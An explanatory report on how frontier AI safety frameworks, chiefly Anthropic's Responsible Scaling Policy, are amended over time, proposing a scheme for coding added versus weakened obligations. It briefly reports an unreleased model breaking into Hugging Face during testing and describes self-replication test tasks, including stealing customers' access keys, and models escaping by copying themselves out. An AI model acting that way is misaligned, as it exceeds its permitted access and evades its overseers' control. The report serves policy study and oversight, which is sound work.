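# Adding versus revising: how AI safety frameworks change from version to version

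## What AI safety frameworks are and how they are versioned

An AI safety framework is a document in which an developer of advanced AI models explains how it tests them for the ability to cause severe harm, and what it will do if a model has that ability. Examples of such harm include helping someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. The best-known frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They apply to "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023 and have changed them often since. Anthropic alone had issued nine versions by July 2026.

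### What a framework contains

METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, compared twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found nine recurring elements. These fall roughly into risk areas, capability thresholds, tests, safeguards, governance and an amendment clause.

The most common risk areas are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Other risks vary by company. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), while Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, covers child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, says in its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that a risk belongs in a framework when AI makes it worse than existing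 tools do, when the harm would be severe and the path to it credible, and when it could happen too quickly or irreversibly for anyone to react. Companies handle most other problems under other policies.

Within each area, the company usually describes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its ordinary precautions stop being enough. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Deciding how much help is significant requires judgement.

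Thresholds defined with numbers can still be hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend looks likely to bring further acceleration. The doubling is relative both to the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and to the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much AI help. Doubling the speed of progress squares a year's growth factor. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times, and at double speed it grows 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic reworked this definition twice between April and July 2026 and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

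Tests, which the industry calls evaluations, show whether a model is near a threshold. A test done carelessly can miss an ability that a determined user would find, so seven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities. Nine cover when or how often the company will test.

Safeguards come in two main kinds. One protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's restrictions. The other uses filters, access controls and monitoring to limit what users can get from the model. Nine of the frameworks have conditions for halting release if the safeguards are not ready, and eight have conditions for halting development in that case.

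A framework's governance rules set out who makes decisions and who checks that the rules are followed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer have the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures.

Last comes the amendment clause. METR found some provision for updating the policy in all twelve frameworks, and capability thresholds in only nine.

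### One if-then commitment, worked through

Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise that if a model reaches a threshold, the company will take stated measures or hold the model back. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a plain version, in which the company promises not to train or release a model that could do catastrophic damage unless its safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

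OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra in 2026 shows how such a promise works. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a small set of dangerous capabilities, including cybersecurity, and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

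In the summer of 2026, internal tests and expert assessments led OpenAI to conclude that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). That doubt was enough to trigger the "then" half. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused work on Astra. The company had also introduced monitoring that adds roughly 20 percent to computing costs, partly because another unreleased model had broken into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face during testing. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and therefore required stronger safeguards.

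In a case like this, the company judges separately whether the model has the dangerous ability and whether the safeguards are good enough to go on anyway. The Frontier Model Forum treats these as two thresholds that work in sequence. A company can loosen an if-then commitment without deleting it by raising the level of ability that triggers it, or by accepting weaker safeguards once a model reaches that level. It can also give the decision to someone more lenient. Any of these changes produces a weakened commitment, one that demands less, applies to fewer cases or is easier to escape.

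The second judgement can change while the text stays the same. Some developers measure risk against a fixed historical baseline. Others consider only how much risk their model adds to what is already available. Under that approach, the tolerable level of risk can rise each time a competitor releases something dangerous, which the Forum calls "risk creep". The Forum also says that a company that holds to a fixed baseline may fall behind rivals with laxer safeguards.

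### From two companies to a dozen

Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind's framework appeared in May 2024.

The idea became an international pledge that same month, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Four more have joined since. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could bring the risk below the threshold. They said their approaches "may evolve" and that they would publicly explain their reasons for any change. The pledge does not require a later framework to be at least as strict as an earlier one.

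By December 2025, METR had listed frameworks from twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six of the original sixteen signatories, including IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung, are not on that list. California law has since required large developers to publish a framework.

### The versions so far

Anthropic gives even its smallest amendments a version number, while OpenAI has published two versions in three years, so the number of versions is a poor guide to how much a company's commitments have changed. The Anthropic dates below are when each version took effect.

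| Company | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 |
| Anthropic | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| Anthropic | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Beta | 18 December 2023 |
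| OpenAI | 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | May 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | February 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | September 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Later update | Reported 23 September 2026 |

Version 3.4 of the RSP was still current in early December 2026. Anthropic's (2026) web page for the policy, last updated on 2 December, lists no later version. OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the text no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, its post on Astra still linked to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, and that version appears to remain in force. Constantin describes most of the framework as dating from December 2023, which would mean that much of the beta was kept in version 2.

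In its most recent change, Google DeepMind added "tracked" capability levels below the existing critical ones, as Rijo reported in September in *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026). Google was using the new levels by October, when it published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has separate assessments for tracked and critical levels.

### Who may change the text

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the Board of Directors approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. The Board must consult the Trust but doesn't need its approval. The same policy does require the Trust's approval for some other decisions, such as the choice of outside reviewers for Anthropic's risk reports.

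The two officers who propose amendments also judge whether a risk assessment is adequate for development to continue, and the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the existing wording. Someone who finds a clause inconvenient may therefore be able to interpret it or propose a new one. The Board's approval is the main check on this.

Anthropic must publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. It does not have to publish a draft or wait for comments. The same procedure applies to every change, whether the company is correcting a typo, tightening a threshold or replacing the whole document.

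### Living documents

Companies defend this freedom by calling each framework a "living document", meaning that they expect to keep amending it as they learn more. OpenAI (2023) used the phrase when it introduced the beta framework, and Anthropic writes that it always intended the RSP to be a living document. "The RSP" is therefore the name of a series of texts, so a claim about what Anthropic has promised needs a version number or a date.

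There is a good case for writing frameworks so that they can be amended, because the science of testing for dangerous capabilities is young. A company that froze its 2023 methods would now be running poor tests to keep its word. But a promise to hold back a model matters most when keeping it is expensive, which is also when the company has most reason to amend it. The label covers changes to both test methods and promises, so readers have to look at the amendments to see which kind they are.

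Amendments work by accretion or revision. Accretion adds clauses, tiers or whole documents and leaves the existing ones in place. Revision removes, replaces, relaxes, tightens or merges what is already there. A single version can contain both. In version 3.4, Anthropic added a duty to disclose, at a high level, where it has redacted the public copy of a risk report. This is an example of accretion, and it required little change because the previous report already met the standard. The same version also revised the rule on who inside the company receives the unredacted report. Previously all staff with regular clearance received it; now Anthropic must share it with at least 200 employees, and the rest of the cleared staff receive a copy with minimal redactions. This revision is a weakened commitment by the definition above, although Anthropic's reason, that some information is too sensitive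 for a fast-growing workforce, is reasonable.

Adding text to a document without removing any can leave old passages that no longer fit the new ones around them. For example, the 2025 edition of METR's survey covers twelve companies, but a sentence in its summary still refers to "all three policies", apparently a leftover from the first edition of August 2024.

Outsiders can see what changed mainly through changelogs and redlines. A changelog is the publisher's own summary of the differences, so the publisher chooses what to mention and how to describe it. A redline is a copy of the new version that marks every insertion and deletion against the old one, which makes it complete but tedious to read. The amendment rule requires Anthropic to provide only a changelog. Anthropic's (2026) online list of versions includes redlines for version 2.2 and for the small updates after 3.0. It has none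 for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, the last of which the company calls a comprehensive rewrite, so readers who want to see every difference between 2.2 and 3.0 have to compare them themselves.

Do AI companies change their safety frameworks mainly by adding to them, or do they also remove, relax and reconcile existing provisions? How does each kind of change affect a framework's internal consistency, the chance of enforcing it, and the chance that an outsider will notice when a commitment has weakened?

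## Why rulebooks tend to grow, and how growth is counted

Most rulebooks, including tax codes, building regulations and staff handbooks, tend to gain provisions faster than they lose them, so it is reasonable to guess that AI safety frameworks do too. Research on institutions, individual psychology and legal texts gives that guess some support. But safety frameworks differ from most rulebooks in ways that could lead companies to cut or loosen them instead, and counting pages is not enough to tell which is happening.

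### Four kinds of gradual change

Political scientists have terms for the ways rules change gradually. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen set them out in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and James Mahoney and Thelen refined them into four kinds of change in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010): layering, displacement, drift and conversion.

Layering, in which lawmakers add new rules without repealing old ones, is the closest to what this reference calls accretion. From the 1970s, for example, the US Congress added tax-favoured private retirement accounts alongside Social Security. In displacement, new rules replace old ones. In 1996, for example, Congress abolished the main federal cash benefit for poor families and created a time-limited one with work requirements.

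Drift happens when the text stays the same but the world changes. The US federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 into the 2020s while inflation reduced its value. In conversion the text may also stay the same, but people put it to a new use. Thelen's example is a German law of 1897 that gave artisans' associations control over apprenticeships. The government intended this as a conservative counterweight to the labour movement, but over the next century the arrangement became the basis of an industrial training system that unions helped run.

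A redline can show layering and displacement, but not drift or conversion, which can happen without an amendment. The "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about is a case of drift.

### Why people add by default

Layering can happen without a political struggle if rule writers never think of deleting anything. Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse, Andrew Hales and Leidy Klotz tested for this kind of oversight in experiments that *Nature* published in 2021. According to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, they first gave 1,585 people eight tasks that allowed either adding or removing things, such as improving a travel itinerary. In one task, participants had to make a grid pattern symmetrical by filling in or clearing squares. Of the 94 people who did it, 73 added squares, 18 removed some, and three rearranged existing ones.

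To find out why, the researchers offered 197 people on a university quad a dollar to fix a Lego structure. A single corner block on top of a wide pillar held up a flat roof over a figurine. Participants had to stop the roof from falling, and each piece they added cost them 10 cents. The cheapest solution was to remove the block and let the roof rest on the pillar. Of the 98 people who weren't told that removing pieces was free, 40 (41 percent) took the block out, compared with 60 of the 99 who were told (61 percent).

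That extra sentence gave participants no new information. When the researchers quizzed them, people in both groups knew that removal was free, Adams explained in an interview for UVA Today's *New UVA Study Finds That Less Is More*. Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions*, describe the findings as a strong preference for adding. The Lego result suggests that at least part of this preference comes from failing to think of removal, since a reminder alone raised the share of removals by 20 percentage points. People who were busy with a second task also added more, which fits the same explanation.

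The evidence closest to rule-writing came from an organisation whose incoming leader had asked stakeholders for ideas. Adams and colleagues counted eight suggestions to add something for every one to remove something. The ratio covers proposals, not the changes the leader later made, and nobody knows what the right ratio would have been.

People may also have good personal reasons to add. Adams pointed out that an addition is easier to show off as a contribution. Hal Arkes, a decision researcher at Ohio State University, told Science News that leaders who add people and money make friends, while "subtraction has serious downsides". *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, a later paper on the bias, cites research in which people got more recognition for additions and rated subtractive changes as less creative. An employee who proposes a new safety commitment will probably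 meet less resistance than one who proposes deleting an old one, even if the old one has become useless.

The finding has only partly held up. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, repeated the Lego and grid tasks with adults in Sweden and the United States and with Swedish children aged nine and ten. On neutral grid patterns, the adults were no more likely to add than to remove. In the Lego task, a bias toward adding appeared only when the researchers grouped people who both added and removed bricks with those who only added. Swedish adults removed more than American adults did, and on the grid task the children added more than the adults. With only 55 adults on each of these tasks, the study doesn't overturn the original result, but it suggests that the bias isn't universal.

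Their third task was a computer game in which players unlocked doors by adding blocks to a platform or removing them. In the final room, players tended to use whichever method had opened the earlier doors. Recent habit therefore seems to matter, and a policy team that has spent a year adding clauses may be more likely to add another.

### Laws and privacy policies

Governments seem to accumulate rules. Christian Adam, Steffen Hurka, Christoph Knill and Yves Steinebach argue in *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* (2019) that democracies answer public demands with new policies and seldom remove old ones. They count combinations of a target, such as a particular pollutant, and an instrument, such as a tax or an emission limit, rather than pages. They think much of this growth reflects real progress, but that it also leaves agencies with more rules than they can implement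 and makes the effect of any single policy hard to isolate. Daniel Katz and colleagues measured the text of laws in *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (2020), and found that federal legislation in the United States and Germany had grown much larger and more complex over about 25 years.

Website privacy policies are a better comparison for AI safety frameworks than legislation is, because a company writes its own privacy policy about its own conduct and can usually amend it when it likes. In the United States these policies also began as mostly voluntary statements, as safety frameworks did. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021) collected more than a million of them from the Internet Archive, covering over 130,000 websites and two decades. The median policy grew from 876 words in the first half of 2009 to 1,522 in the second half of 2019, an increase of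 74 percent, though the paper calls it a doubling. The median reading level also rose, from grade 11.9 in 2000 to grade 13.2 in 2019.

Some of the growth came from new law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to disclose specific details about how they handle personal data. In the first half of that year, privacy policies that used the regulation's vocabulary grew by an average of 136 lines, but their median growth was 20 lines because a few huge rewrites pulled up the average. Other policies grew by an average of 15 lines. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022), which covers 1996 to 2021, found that policies also became less readable, especially around the introduction of new regulations.

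Longer policies were not necessarily more informative. Amos and colleagues compared the policies with earlier measurements of what websites do, and found that the policies consistently left out common tracking technologies. Two of the phrases that spread fastest were "may include" and "may collect", which need not commit a company to anything. The share of policies containing each phrase rose by more than 20 percentage points, and the researchers suggest that policies may be getting vaguer.

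### Reasons to expect the opposite

Adding to a privacy policy usually burdens the company little and often helps it. A paragraph that discloses a new use of data helps the company defend using the data that way. An if-then commitment, by contrast, limits what a company can do, and the company feels that limit when a model gets near the threshold.

In a framework's first year or two, the most demanding thresholds may be so far off that the promises attached to them require no action. That had changed for Anthropic by 10 February 2026, when it reported on Claude Opus 4.6. It concluded that the model did not cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The old threshold was no longer hypothetical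 when Anthropic withdrew it, though the timing doesn't show that the difficulty caused the rewrite. Before that, the same difficulty had led Anthropic to add a promise to write a report on sabotage risk for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6.

A company that breaches a binding rule also has a reason to rewrite it. The first RSP required tests at least every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late. In October 2024 it disclosed the lapse and released a new version that extended the interval to six months. It explained that the short deadline had encouraged rushed work and that the extra days had made the tests better. That explanation is plausible and the delay was trivial, but Anthropic still permanently relaxed a deadline in response to missing it once, which is the opposite of what a theory of accretion predicts.

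Competition also pushes AI developers to loosen their rules. A tax authority doesn't lose business when it keeps an old rule, but an AI developer that holds a model back may lose customers, staff and influence to one that doesn't. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) similarly argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. One company loosening its rules can also make it easier for others to do the same. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it won't follow, but raises the concern that others will treat Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

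Mahoney and Thelen's theory also suggests that layering is unlikely here. They expect layering where defenders of the old rules can block a repeal and the wording leaves little room for reinterpretation. Reformers who can neither delete a rule nor reinterpret it have to add new rules on top of it. Where defenders can't block change, the theory predicts displacement if the rules are tight and conversion if they are loose. At Anthropic, only the Board votes on amendments. Most people who care about an old safety commitment, such as staff safety researchers or outside critics, can embarrass a company for dropping it but have no vote on the change.

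An obvious deletion can still embarrass a company, so one that wants more freedom has a motive to change a definition or an exception instead, perhaps in the same version that adds some transparency measures. If companies do this, their frameworks could grow and weaken at the same time.

### Why word counts mislead

A framework can grow and weaken at once, so its length is poor evidence of how strict it is. Version 2.2 of the RSP, from May 2025, amended a footnote that lists which attackers one of Anthropic's security standards does not have to stop. The earlier footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, which narrowed the commitment regardless of the footnote's length. The change to the testing deadline replaced "three" with "six", which halved the required frequency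 without changing the number of words.

More careful measures of text have similar problems. Amos and colleagues measured the length of an update by subtracting deleted lines from added ones, so a company that deleted 100 lines of promises and wrote 100 lines of hedges would score zero. When they counted how many policies had changed, they ignored any pair of versions more than 95 percent similar. That is sensible for a million web pages, where most small edits are noise, but for safety frameworks the same filter would throw out the May 2025 footnote and most other amendments of that size.

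### A scheme for coding changes

A better unit is the obligation, meaning a statement that the company will or won't do something that is specific enough to check. The coding scheme below is an illustration made for this report, not an established method. A coder compares two versions and gives each changed obligation one of six labels.

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Added | The new version has an obligation with no counterpart in the old one |
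| Removed | An old obligation has no counterpart in the new version |
| Strengthened | The obligation demands more, covers more cases or is harder to escape |
| Weakened | The obligation demands less, covers fewer cases or is easier to escape |
| Redefined | A key term changes, and the effect could go either way |
| Moved | The obligation sits in another section or document and keeps its force |

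The last condition matters because companies can move text into documents that don't bind them. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, for example, contains public goals that the RSP describes as "not hard commitments". If a firm obligation became such a goal, the coder should label it weakened.

The share of pure additions is then

added ÷ (added + removed + strengthened + weakened + redefined + moved).

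A score near 1 means the version changed mostly by addition, and a score near 0 means it changed mostly by revision. A new obligation doesn't count as a pure addition if it only makes up for part of one cut in the same amendment. Without that rule, a company could raise its score by replacing one strong obligation with two weak ones.

### The five changes in version 3.4

Version 3.4 of the RSP is a convenient test because its changelog lists five changes, apart from typo and formatting fixes, and gives reasons for most of them.

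The first change concerns the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic had faced the question of whether the threshold would be met if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down, so that the overall pace of progress stayed the same. Under the new text, it would not be. The natural label for this change is "redefined". A stricter coder would choose "weakened", because someone could previously have argued that such a case met the threshold. The choice depends on the old wording, which reasonable people could read either way.

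The second change weakens the rule on any reading, because it guarantees the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff. It also affects another safeguard in the policy, since Anthropic relies partly on employees who have seen the full report to object if the public copy leaves out too much. Because the number is fixed, the rule could also lose force through drift. If the company had 2,000 cleared employees, 200 would be one in ten of them, and at 8,000 it would be one in forty. Anthropic is still free to share the report more widely than required.

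Third, a risk report now describes Anthropic's models and activities as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. For example, a report published on 30 September with a coverage date of 31 August can omit a model released on 10 September. If Anthropic judges that model to be significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public, a separate clause requires an analysis when the model is released. Otherwise the model can wait for the next report, three to six months later. Anthropic says a fixed date lets its staff write a more thorough report without last-minute updates. The duty covers less than before, so "weakened" seems right, but a coder who gave more weight to the thoroughness might call it "redefined".

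Of the five changes, only the fourth, the duty to disclose redactions, counts as an addition, and even that label is debatable. The policy also has a general aim of keeping redactions to a minimum. If a coder treated disclosure as part of that aim, they would label the change "strengthened", and the share of additions would fall to zero.

The fifth change allows several outside reviewers to divide a risk report among themselves, as long as each part is evaluated by at least one of them. Anthropic calls this a clarification. If the older text already allowed it, nothing has changed and a lenient coder could leave it out. But an outside review is supposed to judge whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks and whether its reasoning is strong. Someone who has read only the chapter on biological weapons can't judge that for the whole report. A coder who thought the old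 text required a single reviewer to see everything would mark this change as "weakened". Marking it as "redefined" is a cautious choice between that and leaving it out.

| Change in version 3.4 | Middle reading | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for automated AI research | Redefined | Weakened | Redefined |
| Who receives unredacted reports | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
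| Coverage date up to 30 days old | Weakened | Weakened | Redefined |
| Disclosure of redactions | Added | Added | Added |
| Review split among reviewers | Redefined | Weakened | Not counted |
| Share of pure additions | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Share weakened | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

Version 3.4 is mostly revision under all three readings. The readings differ much more on how many commitments it weakened, with counts from one to four, and this is the number an outsider would most like to know. Two coders could narrow the range by labelling the changes independently and then comparing their labels, but some disagreement would remain because the older text is ambiguous.

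The coders also have to agree on what counts as one change. The second item cuts access to the full report and adds a promise to send a minimally redacted copy to all cleared staff. A coder who ignored the rule about partial replacements and counted these separately would find two additions among six changes, or 33 percent on the middle reading. Coders can't rely on the changelog's numbering to separate changes, since Anthropic can group its amendments however it likes. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a single heading for "Redaction scope and transparency", which appears to combine the reduced staff access with the new disclosure duty. It is safer to label changes from the redline, which Anthropic provides for this version, and to use the changelog for the reasons behind them.

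The scheme also gives every change the same weight, though these five differ greatly in importance. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold, and some of Anthropic's promises about delaying development depend on the same threshold. Editing the threshold's definition can therefore change when several obligations apply, but that edit counts the same as a disclosure duty that Anthropic was already meeting.

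## Amendments that add and remove together: Anthropic, 2023 to 2025

The first four versions of the RSP, from September 2023 to May 2025, show how a policy changes over years better than one small amendment from 2026 can. They share one basic design, which Anthropic replaced in version 3, so a reader can follow a single promise from one version to the next. Two of the three amendments in this period both added and cut obligations, and the remaining one only cut them.

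### What version 1.0 promised

Anthropic built the first RSP around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 covered models that pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the best models of 2023, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much more than a search engine could. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each level came with measures against theft and misuse. If Anthropic became able to build models that it could not yet protect, it would pause training or delay release.

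Nobody knew in 2023 what ASL-4 should involve, so Anthropic promised to define the levels in steps. It would write the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, the tests for ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model, and so on. The company would then always have a way to tell when a model needed the next set of safeguards.

Version 1.0 also set several specific numbers. Anthropic would test a model each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold. This measure combines the computing power used in training with improvements in technique. The tests were meant to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the danger begins at 600 units, for example, the tests should trigger at 100. A model that just misses triggering them at 99 units would be tested again at 396, still well short of 600.

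Another number concerned elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. A model counted as ASL-3 if someone could bring out the dangerous ability with further work costing less than 1 percent of the original training. If a model cost $100 million to train, testers had to consider what someone who stole it could get it to do by spending just under $1 million.

Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks for self-copying, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to build a working imitation of Anthropic's service at a misspelt web address and use it to steal customers' access keys. One success in ten tries counted as a pass, and a model that passed at least half the tasks triggered ASL-3.

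### The eleven changes in version 2.0

In October 2024 Anthropic presented version 2.0 as the result of a year of "implementation and learning". The policy's attached changelog has eleven headings, which the table sorts by the coding scheme above, on a middle reading.

| Subject | What Anthropic changed | Its stated reason | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "ASL" | The term now covers sets of safeguards, not models | To match safeguards to specific abilities | Redefined |
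| Autonomous replication | A trigger for ASL-3 became a checkpoint | The abilities first listed don't call for ASL-3 | Weakened |
| AI research | New threshold for models that automate or greatly speed up AI research | Progress could outpace risk assessment | Added |
| Form of testing | A written case for safety replaced preset tests | Preset tests can miss new risks or be too cautious | Redefined |
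| Testing interval | Six months instead of three | Frequent rounds crowded out better tests | Weakened |
| Test methods | No more sixfold buffer or 1 percent figure | Methods date quickly, and precise buffers are beyond current science | Weakened |
| ASL-3 safeguards | General standards replaced detailed measures | To adapt as understanding improves | Redefined |
| Security threats | ASL-2 no longer covers distillation; ASL-3 has a list of attackers | ASL-2 models aren't dangerous enough | Removed |
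| Trusted users | Access controls and monitoring replaced red-teaming for trusted and internal use | To suit safeguards to the setting | Redefined |
| Reports | New Capability and Safeguards Reports | To give decision-makers a fuller picture | Added |
| Accountability | New governance duties | None | Added |

Anthropic added an AI research threshold, which a model meets if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it could fit two ordinary years of progress into one. Anthropic estimated that the second condition meant effective compute would grow about 1,000-fold in a year, compared with the usual 35-fold. Anthropic also added a Capability Report, in which it argues that a model is far enough below a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, in which it argues that the protections are good enough for a model above one. The new governance duties include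 telling the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

The new meaning of "ASL" partly formalized what a footnote in version 1.0 had already explained, that the term mainly meant a set of safeguards and only loosely the model that needed them. But the change also let Anthropic require some of those safeguards without the others. An ASL-3 model under version 1.0 needed both the security measures and the measures against misuse, while the minimum under version 2.0 for a model at the AI research threshold was ASL-3 security alone.

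Replacing preset tests with a written case may have made the policy stricter. Anthropic now had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, and if it couldn't, it had to apply the stronger safeguards required for a model that had crossed. The drawback is that outsiders could no longer look up a pass mark, and Anthropic's own executives decided whether the case was good enough.

The ASL-3 safeguards involve the same trade-off. In version 1.0, Anthropic expected red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of a model, to take many dozens of hours per topic. That version also required Anthropic to log ASL-3 inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. Version 2.0 calls for red-teaming that shows attackers are "highly unlikely" to get consistent help, but does not specify the number of hours. For logs, it requires only "any necessary retention". A standard based on results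 makes sense, because a company could spend dozens of hours on red-teaming and still have a system that gives attackers dangerous help, but breaches of such a standard are harder to detect.

### Why Anthropic relaxed the rules on testing, replication and copying

Anthropic had tried and failed to use the sixfold buffer. On its updates page, it disclosed that its tests in one area were never designed to establish the buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Version 2.0 made that practice the rule and called for informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round of tests. It also replaced the 1 percent figure with a requirement that testers match the effort of a realistic attacker.

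This is a real lesson from experience, but it could support a stricter rule as well as a looser one. A company that can't tell how far a model is from danger could leave a larger safety margin. Anthropic's requirement to treat an unresolved case as a crossed threshold provides some of that margin without specifying its size.

Passing the replication tasks automatically triggered ASL-3 under the old policy. The new policy calls for more testing once a model can do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks, and Anthropic aims to have ASL-3 security ready or nearly ready by then. Anthropic said it chose the old trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more. Version 1.0 supports that account, since it already conceded that an ASL-3 model would probably be unable to survive in the real world or get past even simple security.

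*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique, describes a broader loss. The first policy was about "containment", which covered a model escaping by copying itself out as well as a person stealing it. The second covers only "security" and barely mentions escape. The critique concedes that the old ASL-3 measures did little to prevent escape either, so Anthropic mainly dropped a stated aim rather than a working protection.

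Distillation means training a model to imitate another model, using a large number of the other model's answers. Version 1.0 required monitoring for this at ASL-2. Anthropic removed the requirement, reasoning that ASL-2 models have not reached harmful thresholds, so a copy would not be catastrophic either. This is consistent with the policy's focus on catastrophe. But Anthropic added that distillation "remains a concern for more capable models", and the ASL-3 security criteria in the same document don't mention it. Those criteria address the theft of model weights, and distillation doesn't require access to the weights.

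### Five changes outside the changelog of version 2.0

Anthropic introduced its list as the "most notable" changes. Comparing the two texts turns up others, and at least five of them matter here.

The most important amendment, a footnote about competitors in version 2.0, lengthened the policy but made every safeguard in it easier to escape. In version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous model of its own acceptable. It allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible. Under the footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world.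 Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Version 2.0 also dropped cyberattacks as a trigger for ASL-3. Under version 1.0, a model that substantially increased the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack would have qualified as ASL-3, as would one that helped with biological weapons. The new version moved cyberattacks to a list of abilities under "ongoing assessment", with no threshold or required safeguards, and with testing either before or after release. Anthropic explained in the body of the policy that it didn't yet know where to set the threshold, and that the same abilities might help defenders.

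The first policy also committed Anthropic to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause in training. Version 2.0 has no such clause, though a pause is harder to take without a budget for it. Anthropic now promises only to prepare procedures for a pause and to set expectations with "internal stakeholders".

One unlisted change made the policy stricter. Version 1.0 compared a model's help with what people could get from search engines and textbooks "today", and allowed a lower safety level if dangerous information later became easier to find. Version 2.0 fixed the baseline for weapons at the resources available online in 2023. This protects the threshold from the "risk creep" described earlier, though the competitor footnote still allows some of it in the safeguards.

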